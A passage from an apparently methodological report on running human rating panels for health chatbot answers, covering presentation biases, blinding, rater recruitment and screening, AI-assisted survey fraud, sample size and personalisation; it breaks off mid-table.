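Longer answers are likely to be more complete, but the gap on accuracy is more surprising because a longer answer has more room for mistakes. Some of the gap probably reflects a weak opponent rather than length. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons and also had the worst results, so when Claude's answer was the longer one, its opponent was often GPT-5.5, which would have made Claude look good anyway. Splitting the results by length is a useful check, but it can't separate a preference for long answers from the effect of a weak opponent that writes short ones.

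Answer order seems to matter much less than length. On Compar:IA, the answer in position A won 49.94% of the time, and there were enough votes to clearly detect even a half-point advantage. Individual raters could still favour one side in ways that cancel out across many voters but not in a panel of 17, so randomising left and right is still worthwhile.

### Tone, and who the rater thinks is speaking

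Raters can score an answer highly because it is warm or because they trust its stated author, and most studies can't separate the two effects. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) separated the two in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* by varying the text and the label independently.

The researchers took 65 questions that patients had posted on AskDocs, a Reddit forum. Each came with an answer from a physician and one from ChatGPT, which Ayers and colleagues had collected for a 2023 study. Each participant read one question and one answer and imagined being the patient. The researchers randomly chose which answer to show and, separately, whether to label it as written by a physician or a chatbot, so some participants read ChatGPT's answer under a physician's label, or the reverse. Participants gave five ratings from 1 to 5, and the analysis covered 1,454 people.

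| Rating | ChatGPT's text, physician label | ChatGPT's text, chatbot label | Physician's text, physician label | Physician's text, chatbot label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 3.65 | 3.30 | 2.58 | 2.33 |
| Quality | 4.19 | 3.94 | 3.22 | 3.10 |
| Would like a doctor to reply this way | 3.86 | 3.45 | 2.79 | 2.60 |
| Trust | 3.94 | 3.58 | 3.12 | 2.76 |
| How good the answer was | 4.05 | 3.66 | 2.95 | 2.78 |

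The text affected trust more than the label did. ChatGPT's text raised trust by 0.82 points regardless of the label, and a physician label raised it by 0.36 points regardless of who had written the text. People gave the highest ratings to ChatGPT's answers when they believed a physician had written them.

The researchers had 11 assistants code the texts without knowing who wrote each one. ChatGPT's answers contained more reassurance, acknowledgement of the patient's feelings and structure. The physicians' answers seemed much more hurried (2.42 against 1.11 on a three-point scale). But ChatGPT's answers also contained more biomedical information (2.07 against 1.51), so warmth can't explain all of its lead in the ratings.

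All five ratings followed the same pattern, so panel members who are asked separately about empathy, quality and trust may be reporting one overall impression several times.

The comparison wasn't especially fair to physicians, who were unpaid and answering strangers on a forum, and the researchers didn't check whether either set of answers was accurate. The evidence for an effect of the label is also weaker than the evidence for an effect of the text. The researchers recruited 2,484 people but analysed only those who passed several checks, including remembering who had supposedly written the answer. This left 978 people who had seen a physician label and 476 who had seen a chatbot label. If equal numbers started in each group, the checks removed about a fifth of the physician-label group and three fifths of the chatbot-label group, so the people who remained may not be comparable. The text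 comparison doesn't have this weakness, because nearly equal numbers of people read each text under both labels.

### Doctors, nurses and AI nurses

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) measured the effect of the label alone in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*. In two experiments, they showed 2,280 people the same four medical conversations, with the advice attributed to a physician, an AI chatbot, or a physician working with AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought AI was involved, by a little under 0.3 of a standard deviation in the first experiment. Saying that a physician had worked with the AI didn't raise the ratings. The label made no difference to how easy people found the advice to understand, so they weren't just rating everything lower.

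In the second experiment, people who saw an AI label on the advice were also less willing to follow it. Yet 18.5% of them saved a link to the chatbot that had supposedly written it, about the same as the 19.3% who saved a link to the physician's platform. Saving a link is a weak test of trust, but the similar rates suggest that people may dislike an AI label in a questionnaire and still want to try the product.

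Later studies found a similar penalty. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated a physician as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if the description mentioned any use of AI. Even a mention of using it for administrative work lowered the trustworthiness rating from 3.88 to 3.66.

In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg compared the effect of the source label with the effect of the advice itself. In July 2025, they surveyed 1,502 US adults, who each read three conversations in which someone got health advice. Each participant saw the same type of source in all three, either a licensed human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

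One conversation was about eating eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, and another was about whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Half the participants read advice that most people would expect, such as cutting down on saturated fat or getting emergency care. The others read advice that the researchers considered accurate but counterintuitive, such as eating full-fat dairy and fewer carbohydrates, or treating acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely.

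| | Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | Should the person follow it? (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| Intuitive advice | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Counterintuitive advice | 3.12 | 3.12 |

People rated advice highest when it was labelled as coming from a human nurse. Labelling the source an AI nurse rather than ChatGPT didn't improve ratings. Landrum and colleagues conclude that the message matters more than the source. Their results support this for ratings of whether the advice was worth following, where intuitiveness made a difference of 0.28 points and a human label about 0.15. For credibility, the two effects were about the same size.

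The effect of intuitiveness may partly be a preference for caution. The gap in credibility was 0.48 points for chest pain and 0.20 for diet. Someone who can't examine the patient has good reason to prefer "go to the emergency room" to "treat the acid reflux", whether or not they expected that advice. The result is still worrying for developers, because a panel could mark down a correct answer for being unexpected.

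The third conversation was about egg freezing, and the researchers varied its political slant. People rated conservative-leaning advice as less credible (3.06) than neutral (3.42) or liberal-leaning advice (3.34), and the label didn't significantly change this.

The label's effect varies between raters. People who were more sceptical of medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but not the human nurse or ChatGPT. A panel's ratings of AI and human advice may therefore depend on how many sceptics it includes.

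These results matter most when a study compares a chatbot with clinicians. In a comparison of two chatbots, an "AI" label applies to both answers, so most of its effect should cancel out, though the effect of a brand name wouldn't cancel in the same way.

### Citations, explanations and disclaimers

The physician comparison of clinical tools tested the effect of citations by randomly assigning two thirds of physicians to see only the text of the answers and one third to see the text with its citations. A custom display gave both answers the same visual style. The main analysis used the text-only results because the choice and style of citations might reveal which company's system had written an answer.

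When physicians could see the citations, OpenEvidence's win difference on ease of checking rose from 26.2 to 59.7 points and Claude's fell from −8.6 to −34.0. The physicians were right to take citations into account on this question, and the text-only result is arguably the odd one, since it is hard to judge how easily you could check sources that you can't see. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy also grew, from 24.7 to 35.7 points, although the confidence intervals overlap. The sources may have helped physicians recognise accurate answers, or may just have made the answers look more accurate.

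Explanations can have a similar effect. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed people pairs of answers to general questions, one deliberately based on poorer material, and asked which they trusted more. At first, people chose the better answer in only 84 of 300 judgements. When they saw the same pairs with truthful notes about sources or missing information, they chose it in 165. Some notes said outright that the weaker answer had no traceable source, which makes the improvement less impressive. Also, just six of the 21 participants supplied 180 of the 300 judgements. The result without notes is probably more useful for panel designers. People often preferred the weaker answer because it seemed clearer or more practical.

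Disclaimers are harder to assess. Among the risk cards that Zhou and colleagues tested, those about health lowered trust more than general ones. But the people who saw no cards still saw the usual line that AI can make mistakes, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of that line by itself. The cards also made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship. A panel that rates single answers should therefore keep any disclaimer the same throughout. In a side-by-side comparison, a disclaimer on the page applies to both answers, but one that a chatbot includes in its answer affects only that answer.

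### Does blinding hold?

Hiding who wrote an answer doesn't help much if raters can guess. *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* (Nov, Singh and Mann, 2023) reports a January 2023 survey in which 392 US adults saw ten patient questions, each with an answer from either a clinician or ChatGPT. Participants knew that there were five of each and earned a bonus for guessing correctly. They correctly identified 65.5% of ChatGPT's answers and 65.1% of the clinician's, compared with 50% by chance. Success rates ranged from 49% to 85.7% across questions.

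With those success rates, people would believe that a chatbot had written 65.5% of the chatbot's answers and 34.9% of the clinician's, a difference of about 31 percentage points. In the experiment by Ruben and colleagues, a chatbot label lowered trust by 0.36 points. If guessing that a chatbot wrote an answer lowers trust as much as being told so, imperfect blinding would lower the chatbot's trust rating by roughly 0.11 points (0.31 × 0.36) relative to the clinician's. That is small compared with the 0.82-point effect of the text, but it could change which source is rated higher when the ratings are close.

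Newer evidence is more reassuring about whether raters can guess the source. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), licensed mental health clinicians did about as well as chance at telling AI-generated psychological advice from an expert's. The raters and subject differed from those in the earlier work, so this doesn't show that AI text has become harder to spot. The clinicians also gave higher ratings to answers they believed an expert had written. That could be bias, or they may have liked an answer first and then assumed an expert wrote it.

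None of this shows whether raters can tell one chatbot from another. Regular users might recognise a product's habits, such as how it opens an answer or ends with a follow-up question. In the physician comparison, OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy was 33.8 points among physicians with an OpenEvidence account and 22.6 among those without one. The account holders may have recognised its answers or grown used to its way of writing. Its lead among the other physicians suggests recognition can't explain the whole result.

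A simple check is to ask raters which system they think wrote each answer, how sure they are and why. Researchers should ask only after all the ratings are in, because the question makes people look for clues.

### Ways to control presentation

**Format normalisation** is the easiest control to apply. The Personal Health Agent study converted its answers to a standard format, and the physician comparison used the same display style for every system. This removes clues such as fonts and colours without changing the advice. It doesn't remove differences in length or tone, and deleting lists and headings as well can make a long answer harder to read.

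**Length matching** is more intrusive. Nov and colleagues asked ChatGPT to use about as many words as the clinician had. They also deleted its recommendations to consult the patient's healthcare provider, which might have revealed that ChatGPT wrote the answer. That made sense when participants were guessing who wrote each answer, but in a panel judging quality it would remove some of the most important safety advice. A strict word limit could also remove safety advice, because the model may not have room for both a warning and an explanation.

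**Statistical adjustment** leaves the answers alone and corrects the results afterwards. Zilinskas and colleagues added presentation to the Bradley–Terry model. With a single feature, such as length, it becomes

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b + γd

where p is the probability that chatbot A beats chatbot B, and a and b are their strengths on a log scale. The difference in length is d, and γ is how much each unit of length is worth. The model can estimate γ because the same chatbot writes longer answers on some occasions than others.

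Suppose A beats B 60% of the time (odds of 1.5), and its answers are always one standard deviation longer than B's and have one standard deviation more bold text. With the French estimates, the adjusted odds are 1.5 / (1.083 × 1.11), or about 1.25, which is a win rate of 55.5%. On these figures, presentation accounts for nearly half of A's lead.

However, γ also captures any real quality that goes with length. If A's answers are longer because they include warnings that B's leave out, the adjustment removes credit for those warnings. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their adjusted rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that adjustment made the rankings a better measure of capability.

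**Content-preserving rewrites** change the wording while trying to keep the advice the same. In *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite experts' medical answers to be clearer and warmer. On one set of questions, patients' average trust rose from 2.5 for the originals to at least 4.5 for every model's rewrites.

This huge apparent effect of style may be partly due to changes in content. The researchers measured similarity of meaning with a program that, as they acknowledge, can miss a wrong dose or an omitted detail. Expert raters gave the originals 5.0 for accuracy, but four of the five sets of rewrites scored 4.0 or 4.5. The spread of those scores is what two raters would produce, so the drop could reflect one person's opinion. Before using rewrites as a control, a team should have a clinician compare each one with its original, line by line.

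**Deliberate variation** shows most clearly whether presentation causes a change in ratings. A team could write a plain and a formatted version of every answer, each with and without citations, and show each rater one version at random. Because the medical content is the same, any average difference in ratings must come from the presentation. The team can also check whether one feature changes the effect of another, as Ruben and colleagues did with text and label, or test whether a confident tone makes raters miss medical errors. This method needs more answers and raters, so it suits one or two features better than ten.

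### Should researchers remove presentation at all?

A good argument against these controls is that users receive medical content in an answer with a layout, a tone and perhaps some links, all of which affect whether they understand it and can check it. A bold line telling a woman with kidney disease to avoid ibuprofen is better than the same line buried in the sixth paragraph. If researchers remove the bold before the panel sees the answer, they are testing a version that users won't see.

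Blinding also withholds the source from raters, although people who use a health chatbot normally know that it is a chatbot. In Ruben and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT's lead in trust was 0.82 points when both texts had the same label, but 0.46 points when each was labelled correctly. The smaller figure is a better guide to how people would judge the two in practice.

But the argument doesn't justify claiming that a model gives better medical advice when it has only learned to use more headings. The right control depends on what the developer wants to claim.

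| Question | Suitable approach |
|---|---|
| Which product do users prefer? | Show the answers as users would get them, with citations and a truthful AI label, but hide the brand |
| Which system gives better medical advice? | Use the same format for all answers, hide clues to the vendor, have clinicians judge the content and check the results by length |
| Does a feature such as citations or a warm tone raise trust? | Vary that feature at random and keep the content the same |
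| How much does an existing ranking depend on style? | Adjust statistically and publish the rankings from before and after |
| Can an answer be clearer without changing the advice? | Compare the original with a rewrite that a clinician has checked |

A team that can afford only one lay panel should usually show people the answers as they would appear in the product. It can then give clinicians plain versions of the same answers and ask them to judge the medical content. If the panel prefers the new model and the clinicians see no difference, the developer has probably improved the presentation rather than the medical advice, which may well still be worth doing.

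## Who should the raters be, and how are they recruited?

Choosing raters means choosing whose opinion to measure. A retired engineer with kidney disease and a 25-year-old who regularly fills in online surveys may disagree about whether an answer is too long, and both can be right. In practice, the choice often depends on who the developer can reach quickly and cheaply.

### Where to find raters

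| Source | What it offers | Who is missing | Cost in validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd platforms | Many raters within days, at low cost | People who are offline or very ill | Raters are practised at surveys, and some use AI |
| Commercial survey panels | Larger numbers and quotas for age, sex or region | Much the same people | Quality varies by supplier, and some members lie to qualify |
| Clinics | Real patients, including older ones | People who can't get care or are too ill to take part | Raters may be anxious, rushed or keen to please staff |
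| Patient organisations | Long experience of a condition | The newly diagnosed and people who don't join groups | Members may know more than most patients |
| Users of the product | Real questions and real health data | People who gave up on the product or never tried it | Those who remain probably like it |

On crowd platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), registered workers choose from tasks that researchers post. These platforms are cheap to use. Łajewska and Balog's MTurk experiment on trust and explanations cost $316 in total.

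Commercial panels vary more. Some companies recruit their own members, while marketplaces resell access to other companies' members. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) compared 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. Panels with their own members gave better data than marketplaces on nearly every measure, and worked out cheapest once the researchers counted only good responses. Prolific, which has its own members, funded the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

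Finding patients online is harder than finding members of the public, because some people claim conditions they don't have. In a commercial sample of 11,114 US adults, 8% said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, though the US built only two (Mercer, 2026, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*). If a condition affects 2% of adults and 8% of everyone else falsely claims to have it, only about a fifth of the people who pass the screening will be patients. It helps to ask about a long list of conditions, including an invented one, without revealing which condition the study needs.

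Clinics largely avoid this problem because staff can see who has an appointment. Patient organisations offer some of the same assurance, and members of self-help groups took part in testing the DISCERN leaflet checklist. But someone who has had diabetes for 20 years may find an answer clear when a person diagnosed last week would not.

### Radiation questions in three waiting rooms

In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, Jankowski, Mourad and colleagues (2026) recruited patients in radiology waiting rooms in Switzerland, the US and Lebanon. Staff invited them in person, and posters carried a code that people could scan to take part. The analysis included 328 patients who completed the forms in French, English or Arabic.

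Each patient read one of five common questions with two answers, one from an official website and one from ChatGPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. The forms labelled the writers "Author A" and "Author B". Patients rated both answers from 1 to 7, and satisfaction was the main outcome.

| Question | First answer on paper forms | Satisfaction: ChatGPT | Satisfaction: website | Trust: ChatGPT | Trust: website |
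|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of radiation from interventional procedures | Website | 5.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Worry about having had many scans | Website | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Waiting to conceive after X-rays | Website | 5.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Breastfeeding after a CT scan with contrast dye | ChatGPT | 5.9 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| How radiation can treat cancer | ChatGPT | 5.8 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

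Overall, the team estimated ChatGPT's lead at 0.70 points for satisfaction, 0.65 for trust, 0.51 for reassurance and 0.27 for how easy the answer was to understand. Blinding worked fairly well, as ratings of whether AI had written each answer did not differ significantly between the two sources.

The order of the answers is a weakness, because about 85% of patients used paper forms that fixed it for each question. ChatGPT's average lead in satisfaction was about 0.6 points on the questions where its answer came second and 1.25 where it came first. Order can't explain the whole preference, but it may have exaggerated it. One man who found the website's answer on cancer treatment too simple suggested that this might be because he had just read ChatGPT's more detailed answer, which was nine times as long.

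On breastfeeding, the website cited guidance from the American College of Radiology that the dye is safe for mother and baby. According to ChatGPT, the usual recommendation was to stop breastfeeding for a short period. Patients rated ChatGPT's answer over a point higher for trust, although a mother who followed it might stop breastfeeding for no medical reason. Patients did not judge accuracy, which experts had assessed earlier.

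Recruiting patients also doesn't guarantee that they have a stake in the question. The team assigned questions at random, so 30 of the 67 people who rated the breastfeeding answers were men.

### Giving each group the questions it can answer

No single group can judge everything about a health answer. In *COACH meets QUORUM* (March 2026), Ng, van Dijk and colleagues divide the work among users, experts and developers. They tried their evaluation framework, QUORUM, on lifestyle advice that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote for users of Healthy Chronos, a Dutch diary app for people living with the effects of cancer.

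| Group | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 app users | Does the advice fit my situation? | 3.90 out of 5 |
| | Will I follow it? | 3.90 out of 5 |
| | Are the tone and length right? | 4.32 and 4.16 out of 5 |
| 6 cancer information specialists | Is the general health information correct? | 4.02 out of 5 |
| | Are the tone and length right? | 3.73 and 4.00 out of 5 |
| 2 developers | Does each claim about the user match the diary? | 79% did |
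| | Did the system find the relevant diary data? | 97% of claims |
| | Can each piece of general advice be traced to the approved source? | 78% could |

Most of this division makes sense. Developers are a useful addition because they can check claims against a database line by line. (Each user rated an answer about their own diary, which has advantages of its own.)

Only the developers' ratings showed that roughly one in five claims about the user was wrong. The specialists couldn't have found these errors because privacy rules barred them from seeing the diaries. The users could have noticed them, but little in their scores and comments suggested that they did. If Ng and colleagues had used only users and specialists as raters, the advice would have looked better than it was.

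The users also judged 19 answers, the specialists 50 and the developers 10, so some of the differences between groups could come from the answers rather than the raters. A shared set of answers for every group would be better. The two developers were also authors of the paper, so they were checking their own system, and their agreement was only moderate (kappa 0.58). An independent checker with access to the diaries would be more convincing.

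Users said the advice was easy to follow, but 22 of the specialists' comments said it was too hard for someone with basic Dutch. Ng and colleagues suspect that their users were more educated than patients in general. The specialists deal with a broader range of people, so they may have been speaking for patients the app hadn't reached.

### Screening and quality control

A lay panel needs to exclude health professionals, who may recognise errors that ordinary users would miss. If people are asked a direct question such as "Are you a health professional?", they can tell which reply will get them in. Asking for their occupation and any past clinical training makes this less obvious and also identifies retired nurses.

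Researchers often test comprehension before the main task. Łajewska and Balog gave 50 workers a short test on which topics an answer covered. Thirty-six passed, but the workers who went on to take part answered only 71% of later control questions correctly (425 of 600). For a health panel, the test should cover the instructions rather than the medical content. If a rater can't understand an answer about kidney function, the developer needs to know, and excluding that rater would make the answer look clearer than it is.

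Attention checks are meant to catch people who aren't reading. Mercer notes that many traditional checks miss most bogus respondents and can confuse honest ones. Questions about impossible or very unlikely experiences worked better. They flagged 18% of the sample, including people who claimed to use an invented social network called Fizzypress. Before screening, 7% of respondents said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions. After the researchers removed the flagged respondents, 1% did.

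Raters who say yes to everything are a particular problem for yes/no rubrics. If 7% of raters do this and the other 93% mark an answer as dangerous 5% of the time, the measured rate will be about 12% (0.93 × 5% + 7%), more than twice what it should be. If raters are instead asked whether the answer is safe, the same people will make answers look safer than they are. Using both kinds of question makes these raters easier to spot.

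Stricter identity checks can backfire. Mercer also tried keeping only respondents whose names and addresses matched a national voter file. Among those kept, the share who said yes to nearly everything rose to 12%, largely because many honest people had refused to give their details. Patients may be at least as reluctant to prove a diagnosis to a survey company.

A minimum completion time can exclude raters who finished too quickly to have read the answers. A sensible limit depends on the length of the text and allows for fast readers. If the panel includes people who already know the subject, it is safer to record times without a strict cut-off.

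How much training raters need depends on the task. Raters who check whether a citation supports a statistic should practise on examples first and see where they went wrong. But training people to assess whether an answer feels trustworthy would change the reaction the study is meant to measure.

Pay should reflect how long the task takes, including reading. Very high pay for raters with a rare condition gives people a reason to pretend they have it. Bayliff and colleagues (2026) discuss this risk in *Who is really participating?*, a paper on research into young people's mental health crises. Raters also need to know what data the study collects about them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) told participants in advance that the survey would record their typing and mouse movements. They paid participants about $15 an hour, including those they suspected of using AI.

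### When AI fills in the survey

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish between people who use a chatbot to help them answer surveys and programs that complete surveys by themselves. Either would undermine an end-user panel, because the developer would get an autorater's opinions instead of the human opinions it paid for.

The best evidence on how often online workers use chatbots to do their tasks comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to records of 712,930 surveys and other tasks. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one task, they did so in only 1% of tasks, and 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the cases. True usage could be higher, because the workers had volunteered their histories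 and the researchers couldn't see their use of other chatbots.

Participants use AI for ratings as well as for written answers. More than half of the cases of ChatGPT use involved a choice, a rating or another short answer, which Prolific's optional detector for AI-written text doesn't check. Participants also used ChatGPT more often on tasks that took longer or paid more, and reading pairs of medical answers takes a long time. Of the submissions that involved AI even though the instructions banned it, 60 had received a decision, and researchers approved and paid for all of them.

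Suspected AI use among participants varies greatly by recruitment platform. Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two platforms in the summer of 2025. They suspected 8% of the Prolific participants of using AI, compared with 84% of those on MTurk. Łajewska and Balog collected their data on MTurk weeks later. Their qualification test asked about the content of short texts. A language model would probably pass such a test, so it offers limited protection against AI use.

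Fully automated respondents seem to be rarer. The study of 10 platforms detected them in 11% to 16% of MTurk responses and at most 1% elsewhere, and most looked like old-fashioned bots. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI could complete surveys undetected, told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the result because Prolific hasn't shared its detection tool. Robinson reports in *The Bots Have Arrived* that CloudResearch, another panel company, has started finding autonomous AI agents on its platforms. Both companies sell protection against bad data, so independent tests would be valuable.

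Xu and Malkin's results give some idea of which defences work:

- Recording copying and pasting, combined with asking people whether they had used AI, caught every response that the researchers suspected after checking by hand. Nobody knows how many they missed.
- A simple comprehension question helped. Only 67% of suspected AI users got it right, against 91% of the others, perhaps because they used AI for the written questions and clicked through the rest.
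- Asking Prolific workers not to use AI reduced suspected use from four people in 50 to none, though this could be chance.
- Blocking copy and paste on MTurk reduced suspected AI use, but 29% of participants then gave useless replies, such as "yes" to an open question.
- Minimum times would not have helped, because suspected AI users typically took longer than everyone else.

Software that looks for AI-written text is not enough either. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* that existing detectors caught simple AI use but did little better than chance when an AI agent imitated a whole person. Combining several clues from the agent's behaviour worked better.

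Raters who only click on ratings leave few such clues. Asking them for a short written reason after some comparisons gives researchers text to check and may also explain the result. Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking workers across studies because a few people are responsible for most of the AI use. Recruiting in a clinic is slower, but staff can see who is answering.

### Who is missing?

Even the imaging study, which tried harder than most to include different people, had gaps. Only 3% of its patients were 80 or over, and 5% had left education before high school. Patients had to be able to read and to consent, and people who felt too ill or frightened to fill in a form could decline.

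These people might well give different ratings. Someone who reads slowly may prefer a short answer to one that is nine times as long. A person having chemotherapy may find a cheerful tone patronising, or be too tired to follow six suggestions. One QUORUM user objected to being advised to seek help from friends and family, because they found socialising exhausting.

Suppose a panel prefers the longer of two answers 70% of the time, but a fifth of the chatbot's users are poor readers who aren't on the panel and would prefer it only 20% of the time. Across all users, the figure is 60% (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%). The longer answer still wins overall, so the developer may never discover that it is the wrong choice for the poor readers.

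The imaging team translated the English answers into French and Arabic, which kept the content the same for everyone. But translated answers can't show how well ChatGPT would have answered a question asked in Arabic. A developer who wants to know that has to ask the chatbot in Arabic and recruit Arabic speakers to judge the reply.

Adding more volunteers from the same source won't fix these gaps. Weighting, which counts some people's ratings more heavily to match the population, can't help if nobody from the missing group took part. If only one person over 80 took part, weighting makes that person's ratings stand in for those of everyone that age. Langer (2026) notes in *Opt-in Online Research* that the American Association for Public Opinion Research advises against calling volunteer online panels representative and considers it misleading to report a margin of sampling error for them.

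Large-print forms, telephone interviews, interpreters and home visits reach people whom an online panel misses, but they cost more per rating. A developer with a small budget could recruit 20 people with low health literacy and ask them to explain each answer in their own words. That wouldn't produce a reliable win rate, but it could reveal misunderstandings that even a large panel of confident readers wouldn't have.

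### Why 17 or 30 raters can't support subgroup claims

If 10% of a chatbot's users have low health literacy, a random panel of 17 users will include one or two of them on average and has a 17% chance of including none. A panel of 30 will include three on average. If two of those three prefer the new model, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all low-literacy users who prefer it runs from about 9% to 99%.

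Comparing two larger groups isn't much better. Before starting, the imaging team calculated that it needed 279 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point preference on its seven-point scale, assuming that the gap between a patient's two ratings had a standard deviation of 2.97. On the same assumption, a study with 15 older and 15 younger raters could reliably detect a difference between the groups' preferences only if it were at least about three points, or more than four points with 17 raters in total. By comparison, ChatGPT's overall lead in satisfaction was 0.70.

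Detecting a half-point difference between two equal groups would take about 1,110 people, four times as many as detecting a half-point preference overall. If each person rates more answers, their own ratings become less noisy, but researchers still don't learn how much other people in the group would differ from them.

In Mercer's survey, the unlikely-experience questions flagged people who said they were Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than non-Hispanic White respondents. Mercer thinks this is probably because insincere respondents often falsely claim to be Hispanic. A small subgroup in an online panel may therefore contain an unusually high share of people who don't belong to it.

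With a small panel, researchers can't conclude that older people prefer the new model or that age makes no difference. They can still report what individual raters said, and a surprising comment from one older rater may be a good reason to run a larger study.

### What a report should disclose

CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, is a reporting guide for studies of chatbots that give health advice. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a study of vegetarian and vegan nutrition advice, followed CHART and reported details such as the exact models, the dates and sources of the questions, how the team collected and judged the answers, and how it chose the sample size. CHART also stresses reporting potentially harmful answers, according to *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*.

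*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* presents QUEST, a guide to designing evaluations. QUEST begins with planning, when researchers define the model's purpose and who will use it or be affected by it. It has 13 qualities to evaluate, in five groups: quality of information, understanding and reasoning, expression style, safety and harm, and trust and confidence. The imaging team based its four ratings on QUEST. A study can follow the framework without having every rater score all 13 qualities.

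For an end-user panel, a useful report would also give:

- where and when the team recruited raters, how many people it invited, how many finished, and how many it excluded for each reason
- raters' ages, education, languages, relevant health conditions and experience with chatbots, and whether anyone confirmed that the patients were patients
- the full wording of every question and instruction, with the answers as raters saw them
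- how many answers each person rated, how long they took, what training and pay they received, and whether they were allowed to use AI
- the results before and after exclusions, so that readers can see whether the screening changed the outcome

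## How can raters tell whether an answer is personalised?

Personalisation is hard to rate because it depends on facts about the asker that the rater may not have. In the Google study of health records, Sayres and colleagues paired a question about how to stop feeling dizzy with the record of a woman who was 13 weeks pregnant with a threatened miscarriage. When a model answered without the record, it suggested sitting down and drinking water, and listed symptoms that would make dizziness an emergency, such as chest pain. Most people would find that answer sensible, but a clinician who had read the record pointed out that it never mentioned blood loss, which could be causing the dizziness and would need immediate care.

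Raters can also give credit for personal details that add nothing. On the Personal Health Agent panel, over 95% of both systems' answers passed the yes/no question about whether they used the asker's information, because using it anywhere in the answer was enough to pass.

Suppose the woman who asked about ibuprofen has 20 facts in her record, and three are relevant to her question: her kidney disease, her ramipril and her age. An answer mentions the kidney disease and the ramipril, but also her hay fever, her job and last year's flu jab. It uses two of the three relevant facts (67%), and two of the five facts it mentions are relevant (40%). A rater who only counts personal details would score it above an answer that mentioned just the three relevant facts.

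A rater without the record can estimate the 40%, because all five facts are in the answer, but not the 67%, which depends on what the answer left out. Neither figure measures whether the answer drew the right conclusion about her kidneys.

### Raters with an invented profile

The simplest method is to give raters a short description of a fictional person and ask how well the answer suits that person. All raters can judge the same answers, so researchers can measure how often they agree, and no patient has to share a medical record.

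In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much a user's profile changes the safety score an answer receives. People with experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of invented clients who were more or less vulnerable, for example because of chronic illness, isolation or debt. Three leading models of the time answered questions that anybody might ask, without seeing the profiles. An autorater then scored the safety of each answer twice on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for the person in a profile. When the autorater considered the profile, the score fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for the most vulnerable people, and stayed about the same or rose slightly for the least vulnerable.

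The answers were identical, so the drop came entirely from the information given to the autorater. The lower score could still be wrong, because an autorater given a description of an isolated, chronically ill person may predict harm whatever the answer says. The team did not check the autorater's scores against experts, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

The team also tried adding facts from the profiles to the questions, as a real user might. With up to five facts, the score for the most vulnerable people rose to almost 4, still about a point below the score for a generic user. The facts people said they would share were nearly the same as those professionals considered most relevant. On health questions, the two groups' top fives had 4.5 facts in common on average. But both groups were ranking a list of 14 standard items, such as income and debt. Picking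 an item from a list is easier than thinking to mention it, and people may not share in practice what they say they would.

Invented profiles are also too tidy. If a profile contains six facts, raters will look for those six, and the model has little irrelevant material to ignore. A real record might have hundreds of facts, most of them irrelevant to the question.

The instructions given to raters also matter. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of coding help, raters read a description of a user and chose which of two answers served that person better. The researchers told them that correctness was not the criterion. This is a reasonable way to separate fit from accuracy in coding, but it is harder to defend in health, because advice that damages someone's kidneys doesn't suit them. A health panel could use the same instruction only if someone else checked the answers for medical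 accuracy.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a more precise task. Raters considered one relevant fact about a user at a time and said which of two answers they preferred given that fact. A developer can then see, for example, that raters preferred one answer given the user's diet but the other given their medicines.

### Clinicians with a real record

The health-record study, which Google published in May 2026, used 1,945 real records for its 2,257 questions. Raters always saw the full notes, which averaged nearly 13,000 words, while the short summaries averaged 269.

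About 38% of the questions came from nurses' notes of real phone calls, so the question and the record belonged to the same patient. Others were web searches, which a model matched to plausible records. The rest were templates such as "Is it safe to take this medicine with my condition?", which a model filled in from the record. The team chose questions for which a record was likely to be relevant, so the results don't apply to every health question.

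| Helpfulness (−1 to 1) | No record | Short summary | Full notes |
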